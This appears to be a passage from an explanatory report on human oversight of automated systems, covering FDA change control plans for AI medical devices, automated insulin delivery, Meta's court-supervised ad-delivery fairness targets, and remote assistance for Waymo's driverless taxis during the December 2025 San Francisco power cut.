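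Reusing the same test images also makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. If a retrained model that is no better has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a maker that tries 20 independent times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass. FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people and programs that train the model, but a maker that repeatedly chooses versions by their test results still learns something about the test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies the related problem of controlling false positives when an AI analyst evaluates one study after another while its method keeps changing.

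### How many devices have a plan, and who releases the updates

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* counts more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025. The FDA authorised many of these before the statute existed, so plans are probably rarer among all authorised devices than among those from 2024.

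FDA considers three kinds of change suitable for advance authorisation: better performance from retraining on new data, compatibility with new inputs or equipment, and some changes in use, such as a version for a particular group of patients. It does not allow a new intended use.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a real plan works. The model stays fixed between updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

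A plan can in principle let the software retrain and update itself. FDA says it will consider such plans, and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. But in all the examples above, the maker retrains and tests the model before release. The published count does not show whether any authorised plan skips that step.

Makers could also automate the testing by having a language model grade each new version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge selects. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine. Without an answer, updates could meet a plan's pass marks without anyone knowing whether those marks measure anything useful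 to patients.

### An insulin dose every five minutes

Automated insulin delivery systems have for years used a fast controller that operates within fixed limits. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In an automated system, a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the dose from an insulin pump about every five minutes, or about 288 times a day. About 96 of those adjustments happen during eight hours of sleep, so the user cannot approve them all.

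Control-IQ, a system from the American company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It increases the background insulin dose if the prediction is above 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the user has received half of a normal day's insulin within two hours, the program suspends delivery for at least five minutes. If the program receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate set in advance. An alarm sounds at 55 mg/dL.

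Suppose a user needs 40 units of insulin a day, half of it as background insulin. By a common rule of thumb, one unit lowers her glucose by about 45 mg/dL. Her background dose for five minutes is 0.07 units, which lowers it by about 3 mg/dL. One wrong decision therefore hardly matters, but as with Knight Capital's orders, many of them can add up to serious harm.

The two-hour limit for this user is 20 units, which would nominally lower her glucose by 900 mg/dL, several times more than she could safely absorb without eating. The limit must allow for large meals, so it can stop a runaway pump but does not make every smaller dose safe. Predicting low glucose and suspending delivery early protects her more.

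Suspending insulin delivery also has a limit, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, which keeps acting for several hours. Stopping the background dose for an hour withholds 0.83 units, which would have lowered blood glucose by about 37 mg/dL. After an overdose of five units, the user has to eat sugar, or someone else has to help her. Unlike Auto GCAS, which can save an unconscious pilot, the insulin system still depends on a person in its worst emergencies.

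### What the trials found

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigning 112 people to the system and 56 to a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

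The iLet, from the American company Beta Bionics, goes further by adjusting its own settings to each user. It starts with only the user's body weight and learns from how their glucose responds. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), the Bionic Pancreas Research Group compared it with standard care in 326 people over 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent with standard care.

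Severe low glucose occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care. The difference was not statistically significant. In a trial of this size and length, these rates correspond to about ten events with the iLet and three with standard care, too few to tell whether the device raises or lowers the risk.

FDA cleared the iLet in 2023. The device changes a user's settings without anyone approving each change, but FDA reviewed the rule it uses to make those changes as part of the product. Such a device can keep learning without a change control plan as long as its maker does not change the learning rule. As with self-tuning flight controllers, its safety depends on limits on how far learning can change its behaviour.

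### Who watches what, and what has failed

The user tells most of these systems about meals, responds to alarms, and replaces the sensor and the tube that carries the insulin. Her clinician chooses the initial settings and reviews the results every few months. A system makes 25,920 dosing decisions in ninety days, so the clinician looks at averages and patterns rather than each decision. The maker sets the dosing rules and limits and investigates complaints. The FDA authorises the system, collects reports of harm and oversees recalls.

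Users also decide whether to leave the automation on. Lal and colleagues followed 79 people who had started using automatic dosing on an earlier Medtronic pump (*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, 2019). A third stopped using it within a year, most often because of problems with the sensor. As with Auto GCAS, people lose the benefit of a system if it interrupts them so often that they switch it off.

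Several serious failures began outside the dosing program. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the phone app that displays data from its insulin pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's recall notice listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. A plan's impact assessment should cover effects like this, where an update to a display app interrupts treatment.

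A recall of the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, announced in late 2023, concerned a fault in the part of the system that users operate themselves. If a user changed a mealtime dose and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored the decimal point, so .5 units became 5. The user still had to confirm the dose but, as with Citigroup's warnings, this check relied on the same person who had entered it.

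Sensors can fail too. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings over long periods. It reported 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, but a dosing program that used such a reading would withhold insulin the user needed, and limits on the dose could not correct the reading.

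Change control plans could also cover devices that do not use AI. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general as a priority. This matters for insulin delivery because many dosing programs use conventional control methods rather than AI.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include most medical AI. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

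*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) compares the European and American approaches. In the United States, FDA handles these changes as the regulator for one sector, while the EU's AI Act covers learning systems in many. Article 43(4) of the Act calls for changes to the system "and its performance" to be determined in advance, but does not itself specify a protocol like FDA's sequence of data collection, retraining, testing and release.

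*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that a medical AI system must comply with both the AI Act and European device law. A change that Article 43(4) of the Act exempts from a new assessment may therefore still need approval as a change to the device. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so there is no record of how the two sets of rules work together in practice.

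Article 15(4) requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and a doctor treats her in time. The record then shows a warning followed by no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. If the maker retrains the program on many such records, it may learn to stop warning about patients like her. To avoid this, the maker has to record and account for what the doctor did in response, or collect some data from places where the program was not in use. FDA's requirement for separate test data does not solve the problem by itself, because the test records may contain the same error.

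### When the patients change instead of the software

A change control plan governs changes to the software, but a device can also perform worse while its software stays the same, which engineers call model drift. For example, a program might correctly identify 90 per cent of ill patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones. If 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it gives 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If the hospital begins screening healthier people and only 20 in 1,000 are ill, it gives 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the share of alerts that are correct falls from half to about one in six.

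Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that became unreliable even though it had not changed. In April 2020, staff at the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the program was giving spurious alerts.

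The usual reply to this objection is to monitor devices after they reach the market. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift. Hospitals can do some of this monitoring themselves. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers watch for drift, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to require retraining. If the harm is serious, FDA can order changes or a recall. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites these powers in rating the agency's ability to correct problems as strong.

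Those powers depend on someone noticing the problem. FDA's database of adverse events contains the cases that people recognise and report. If a program fails to flag a misplaced feeding tube and the radiologist finds it an hour later, people may not connect the delay with the program. FDA asks makers how they will track diagnostic errors that do not count as adverse events, but leaves the method to them. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that regulators have not specified how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes continuous measures, including how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, with fixed bounds, so that a device close to a bound would receive more scrutiny.

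FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for returning a device to an earlier version. Rolling back works when an update caused the harm, as it did at Cloudflare. It does not help when the patient population has changed, because the earlier version was also built for the previous population. The maker then has to retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.

A maker can foresee that drift will occur without knowing its cause, so a plan can cover more than the specific changes its maker predicted. FDA gives observed drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. If new scanners make the images sharper, the maker can collect new examples, retrain the model and apply the original pass marks.

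This fails if doctors revise the definition of the disease, because the old pass marks measure agreement with a definition doctors no longer use. Like the ventilator program's maker, a maker that adopts the new definition as its reference standard likely needs a new authorisation. FDA can then review a change that nobody could have tested in advance, but until the new version is authorised, hospitals must choose between an outdated program and none.

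## Advertisement delivery: a court settlement that set a measurable target

When a website shows an ad for a flat to one person and not to her neighbour, there is usually no error to point to, as there is when a radiologist finds a misplaced feeding tube that a program overlooked. Any harm appears only in the totals across many viewers. In 2022 the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit over housing ads, and Meta agreed to meet numerical targets for who sees them.

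### An auction for every space

When a Facebook user scrolls towards a space for an ad, Meta's software gathers the ads aimed at people like her and holds an auction among them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

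The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 a click for an ad, the best rival ad is worth 5 cents, and the quality scores are zero. If the software predicts a 3 per cent chance that Ann will click, the landlord's ad is worth 6 cents and wins. If it predicts a 2 per cent chance for Ben, the ad is worth 4 cents and loses. If the predictions for most women are like Ann's and those for most men are like Ben's, nearly all the impressions (single displays of the ad) will go to women, even though the landlord asked to reach everyone in the city and the predictions differ by only one percentage point.

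Bids from competing advertisers can also skew who sees an ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw it, largely because other advertisers pay more to reach young women.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran several job ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent female. Imana and colleagues credit this work as the first to separate the effect of the platform's algorithms from that of the advertiser's choices. In 2021 three researchers compared ads for delivery drivers at two companies. Facebook showed the two companies' ads to different mixes of men and women, and because the jobs had similar requirements, differences in qualifications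 could not explain the skew.

### The lawsuit and the agreement

The US housing department opened a complaint against Facebook in 2018, and the Justice Department sued the company, now called Meta, in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this was the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The suit challenged two ways of targeting ads and the algorithm that delivered them. According to a Justice Department court memorandum, the suit alleged that when a protected trait such as race or sex predicted engagement with an ad, the delivery algorithms used that trait to help choose who saw it. Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Act applied to this conduct.

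Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and withdrew a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing ads.

The agreement did not yet set a standard for how well the system had to work. Meta's staff and government lawyers were to meet every month to discuss test results, and then agree on numerical targets by December. If they failed, the agreement would lapse, and the U.S. Department of Justice said it would then proceed with the litigation. The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, after a short extension.

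This order of events meant nobody had to set a target without knowing what the software could do. But it also tied the target to the performance of a system Meta designed, and the resulting figures do not show how much skew is harmless.

### What the target measures

The measure compares two groups of people. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The actual audience consists of those who were shown the ad in question. For each demographic group g, let e be its share of the eligible audience and d its share of the ad's impressions. The variance is then

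V = ½ Σ |e − d|,

summed over the groups. It equals the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with variance in statistics.

The baseline is each group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads each person sees. If 50 women see 60 ads each and 50 men see 40 each, the baseline is 60 per cent women. People who rarely use Facebook have little effect on it. The baseline includes only people within the advertiser's permitted targeting, so an ad aimed at a mostly white town has a mostly white baseline.

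In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit, which the parties call coverage:

| Ads with | Group | Variance at most | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
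| | Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

The December figures then applied until the agreement was due to end, on 27 June 2026.

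### How the system corrects an audience

Meta's engineers describe the system in a technical paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It is a feedback loop like a thermostat's, with the ad's audience in place of the room's temperature:

1. The software counts an ad's impressions in batches. It takes sex from users' profiles.
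2. Meta does not store its users' race, so the software estimates it from surnames and postcodes, using US census statistics. This yields a probability for each group, and Meta uses a threshold of 50 per cent to decide whether a user counts towards a group. The software then totals each batch by group.
3. It adds random noise to the totals, to make it hard for anyone to work out a particular user's race from them.
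4. It compares the totals with the eligible audience and notes which groups have received too few impressions so far.
5. The next time the ad enters an auction, one trained controller for sex and another for race each vote on whether to raise the bid for the user in question.
6. If both vote to raise it, the software multiplies the bid by a fixed factor. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a second version, lowers it. The auction then runs as usual.

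The controllers receive the direction of each gap and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. The summary is built from data about which ads people click, and none of its inputs directly states those traits. During training, the controllers learned for which kinds of user a higher bid tended to narrow a gap. They can therefore steer delivery only as far as behaviour on the platform is associated with sex and race.

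The raised bid brings a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40 per cent of the time. In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the version that could raise or lower bids cut the share of ads above the 10 per cent limit by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54 per cent for sex and 30 per cent for race. Both versions had done better in simulation, partly because the simulator did not fully reproduce real auctions.

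Protecting privacy makes the correction slower and less accurate, since the controllers work from totals that are late and deliberately blurred.

### From 65 per cent women to 50

Suppose the landlord's eligible audience is 50 per cent women, and 650 of the first 1,000 impressions go to women. The variance is ½(|0.50 − 0.65| + |0.50 − 0.35|) = 0.15, or 15 per cent, which is above both limits.

The software now raises the bid for users like Ben and lowers it for users like Ann. A 30 per cent increase makes the ad worth 5.2 cents for Ben, enough to beat the rival's 5 cents. A 20 per cent cut makes it worth 4.8 cents for Ann, and it loses. Because many users resemble neither of them closely, suppose that 45 per cent of later impressions go to women:

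| Total impressions | Impressions shown to women | Women's share | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 650 | 65% | 15% |
| 1,334 | 800 | 60% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 0% |

The measure counts all impressions since the ad began, so the software has to favour men for a while to make up for the early skew. If it split the later impressions equally, the ad would need 3,000 in total to reach the 5 per cent limit. An ad that ended after 1,200 impressions would exceed even the 10 per cent limit in this example. Such cases are one reason the target allows some ads to fail.

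The parties decided beforehand what the system was for and how much deviation they would tolerate. The software makes the corrections, and nobody at Meta or in the government approves any of these bids.

### What the reviewer checked

The agreement required Meta to report its results every four months to an independent reviewer. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. If Guidehouse found that Meta had missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could begin a dispute procedure, with at least 60 days of talks before a judge heard the matter. A judge would normally act about ten months after the first missed period began, long after most of the ads had ended. The court's role was to keep Meta from neglecting the system, and it could do little for people who had missed an ad.

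Meta met the targets in each of the periods below. The figures are for race and ethnicity, the harder of the two, in ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Period ending | Ads within 10% (target) | Ads within 5% (target) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| August 2023 | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| December 2023 | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| August 2024 | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

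The first two rows come from Guidehouse's 2023 reports. The August report shows comfortable margins. The margin was thinnest in December 2023, when Guidehouse found Meta 1.2 percentage points above the main target for race. The last row comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which also found 93.7 per cent of ads within 10 per cent for sex, against a target of 90.2 per cent.

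In these reports Guidehouse's figures match Meta's exactly. The match is good evidence that the arithmetic was right but little evidence that the underlying data were accurate, since Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no ads of its own, so it could not independently confirm who had seen which ads.

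They describe Guidehouse's work as simply recomputing the results, which is a little unfair, because Guidehouse also built an artificial data set to test Meta's sampling, its estimates of race and the added noise. Guidehouse found that coverage is sensitive to the 50 per cent threshold for assigning users to a racial group, but considered that threshold reasonable. It also found that the calculation omits some impressions, for instance where a user's sex or area is unknown. For the 2024 period, it concluded that these omissions and the undersized samples it had noticed had too little effect to change the verdict.

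### An outside test with $20 ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service rather than housing, because running a housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter register, which records race and sex.

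The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex. In all 18 race pairs, the variance was above 10 per cent without the label and below 10 per cent with it, and in 15 of them the label brought it below 5 per cent. The variance for sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads, so there was little to correct.

These results support the official reports. However, outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labelled ads. If the system consistently steered ads towards the wrong mix of people, the estimate would be wrong in the same way and the labelled ads would still look accurate.

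The labelled ads also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. Most of the cost increase follows from the lower reach, because reaching 9.8 per cent fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11 per cent. The two versions of an ad went to separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so differences in competition may explain part of the gap. Guidehouse could not have noticed the effect because it received no information on costs.

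### Meeting the target while fewer people see the ad

A skewed audience can be balanced by showing an ad more to the neglected group or less to the favoured one. In the landlord's case, cutting women's impressions from 650 to 350 would bring the variance to zero without showing the ad to any more men. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that the targets permit this "leveling down", and Imana and colleagues observed it. In four of six paired tests of the hair-product ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

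Counting impressions instead of people can also hide unequal delivery. The same researchers point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

A small minority can also lose most of its share of impressions within the permitted limits. If 12 per cent of the eligible audience is Black and 2 per cent of the impressions go to Black users, the variance can be exactly 10 per cent, which meets the looser limit. The stricter limit would still allow their share to fall from 12 to 7 per cent. Because the measure treats sex and race separately, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could score zero on both while no Black woman saw it.

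The target was still useful despite these gaps. The outside test found a large reduction in racial skew, and before the settlement Meta had no duty to measure skew. Most of the gaps come from the choice of measure, which the parties could have changed. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people reached and requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total impressions.

They also tried a cruder method, dividing the $20 equally among four groups (Black and white men and women) and running a separate ad for each. In most of their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Balancing the audience therefore does not have to reduce reach. Landlords could not easily do this themselves, because the settlement keeps Meta from letting them target ads by race or sex, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

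### The ads and harms outside the target

The Fair Housing Act protects seven traits: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The target covers only sex and four broad categories of estimated race and ethnicity. An ad could fully meet the target even if the software did not show it to families with children.

The target also lets 19 per cent of ads exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, and an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. If the exempt ads were the largest ones, they would account for 79 per cent of all impressions. The researchers do not claim that Meta chooses the exempt ads this way, but the reviewer's published figures would not show it if it did. Separate targets for small and large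 campaigns would prevent the exemptions from being concentrated among the largest ads.

The settlement did not cover job or credit ads, although much of the earlier research concerned job ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system to both voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no label. The test showed one ad to three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job ads in general, but it suggests that the same software corrects much less where Meta sets the tolerance itself and nobody outside the company checks it.

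### After June 2026

It is unclear whether the parties extended the agreement beyond 27 June 2026 or whether Meta still runs the system. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so it does not show whether Meta met the targets in the agreement's final year and a half.

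If the agreement ended on schedule, the targets, the reports and the court's power to enforce them ended too. Meta could then loosen the limits or switch the system off without breaching the agreement. The Fair Housing Act would still apply, and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices would have expired. To bring a new case, the government would need evidence about who sees housing ads, which Meta would no longer have to report. Outsiders can still collect some of that evidence. Repeating the 36 paired tests, which cost at most $1,440 at $20 an ad, would show whether the housing label still changes an ad's audience.

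## Driverless taxis: when many machines ask for a person at once

Meta's software corrects an ad's audience without involving a person. A driverless taxi also makes nearly all its decisions alone, but in an unclear situation it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. This is a form of escalation, in which a system hands a case to a person under conditions set in advance. A few people can serve a large fleet this way if the cars do not all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests that staff fell behind and cars waited at junctions.

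### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, the car drives itself while a person gives it information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US Senate inquiry that its remote assistants cannot drive a truck and that the truck follows their suggestions only if it can do so safely.

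Waymo described a similar arrangement in its letter to the same inquiry. Each request goes to an assistant in a shared pool who is free and certified for that task, and assistants do not watch particular cars. The exchange typically lasts seconds. In most cases the software resolves the issue itself before anyone answers.

Who holds authority depends on what the car is doing:

| Situation | Who operates the car | Who decides whether it goes on |
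|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The software | The software |
| The software requests advice but can continue | The software | The software, which may reject the advice |
| A Waymo car waits for confirmation at a dark traffic light | The software | In effect, the assistant |
| A Tesla assistant takes control, at up to 10 miles per hour | The assistant | The assistant |
| A firefighter moves a stranded car | The firefighter | The firefighter |

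In Baum and Laux's terms, an assistant is in the loop when a car cannot proceed without her answer. Waymo describes its assistants as advisers, which fits most of their work but not this case.

The software's ability to reject advice is also an imperfect safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

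The same report criticises the signal delay between car and assistant. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Such delays can make remote driving dangerous, but for a car stopped at a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than waiting several minutes for an assistant.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

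A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

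Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. These stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the remaining 60 or so.

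Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and the filing does not count them separately. It also does not give the number of requests, how long cars waited for answers or how many assistants were on duty. The nearest staffing figure comes from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

San Francisco's transport agency supplied the city's side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

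| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
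| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of driverless cars causing trouble |

Emergency dispatchers also struggled to reach the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had delayed its hotline answers too. The power cut therefore weakened both the ordinary and emergency channels for help.

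The surge does not explain every incident, because the firefighters encountered the stopped car well before the surge began. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount, but says it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports him. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, then took almost another hour to suspend the service. But engineers had also chosen to make cars wait at junctions until someone answered, so a shortage of staff led to blocked streets. Suspending the service did not clear the streets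 at once, because cars returning to a depot could still meet dark signals on the way.

### Four assistants or a hundred

The average number of busy assistants equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each answer takes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one request every two hours, about 8 requests arrive each minute and 4.2 assistants are busy on average. If each car sends one every five minutes, 200 arrive each minute and an average of 100 assistants are busy.

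If cars sent requests independently, a company would need a few spare people because requests sometimes bunch by chance. The table compares waits on an ordinary day, when requests are independent, with waits when one cause makes all 1,000 cars send requests at once. The ordinary waits come from a standard queueing formula that allows for some answers taking longer than others.

| Assistants on duty | Average wait on an ordinary day | Time to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests |
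|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 6 | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 8 | Less than 1 second | 63 minutes |
| 70 | Almost none | About 7 minutes |
| 250 | Almost none | 2 minutes |

Eight assistants seem more than enough on an ordinary day, but a daily average would not show how poorly they handle a surge. The fleet normally sends 12,000 requests a day, which keeps an average of 4.2 assistants busy. Another 1,000 requests would raise that average only to 4.5, even if they all arrived in the same second and some cars waited an hour.

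A power cut that lasts is worse, because a car that receives an answer will soon reach another dark junction. If each car drives for four and a half minutes before it needs help again, and eight assistants can release 16 cars a minute, only about 72 cars would eventually be moving at any time. The other 928 would wait about 58 minutes each. More than 800 cars would already be waiting after ten minutes.

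A worldwide pool of assistants helps when the trouble is local, because those who usually serve Phoenix can answer cars in San Francisco. It helps less if a faulty software update confuses cars everywhere. Extra assistants also cannot help a car that has lost its connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

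### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". A common formula, which Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1,

where NT is the time a machine can run unattended and IT is the time a person must spend on it before it can run alone again. With a request every two hours, one person could handle 240 of the cars in the example. During the power cut, she could handle ten. The cars and the assistant are the same in both cases, so a single approved ratio of people to cars would mean little without the conditions it assumes.

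The formula also assumes that requests arrive one after another. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell included the time that simulated drones spent waiting for their operator in the calculation, and the predicted fan-out fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. A taxi that sends a request avoids much of that problem, but it still has to queue, and the assistant needs time to understand an unfamiliar street.

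Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation. Performance dropped significantly at 16, and the results suggested that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Waymo's assistants take one short request at a time instead of following several vehicles, so the missile limit cannot be used to set the number of taxis per assistant. The 70 per cent threshold may be more applicable, although the experiment did not test this kind of work. Staying within it would require six assistants on the ordinary day in the example and 143 during the power cut.

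### Remedies and their costs

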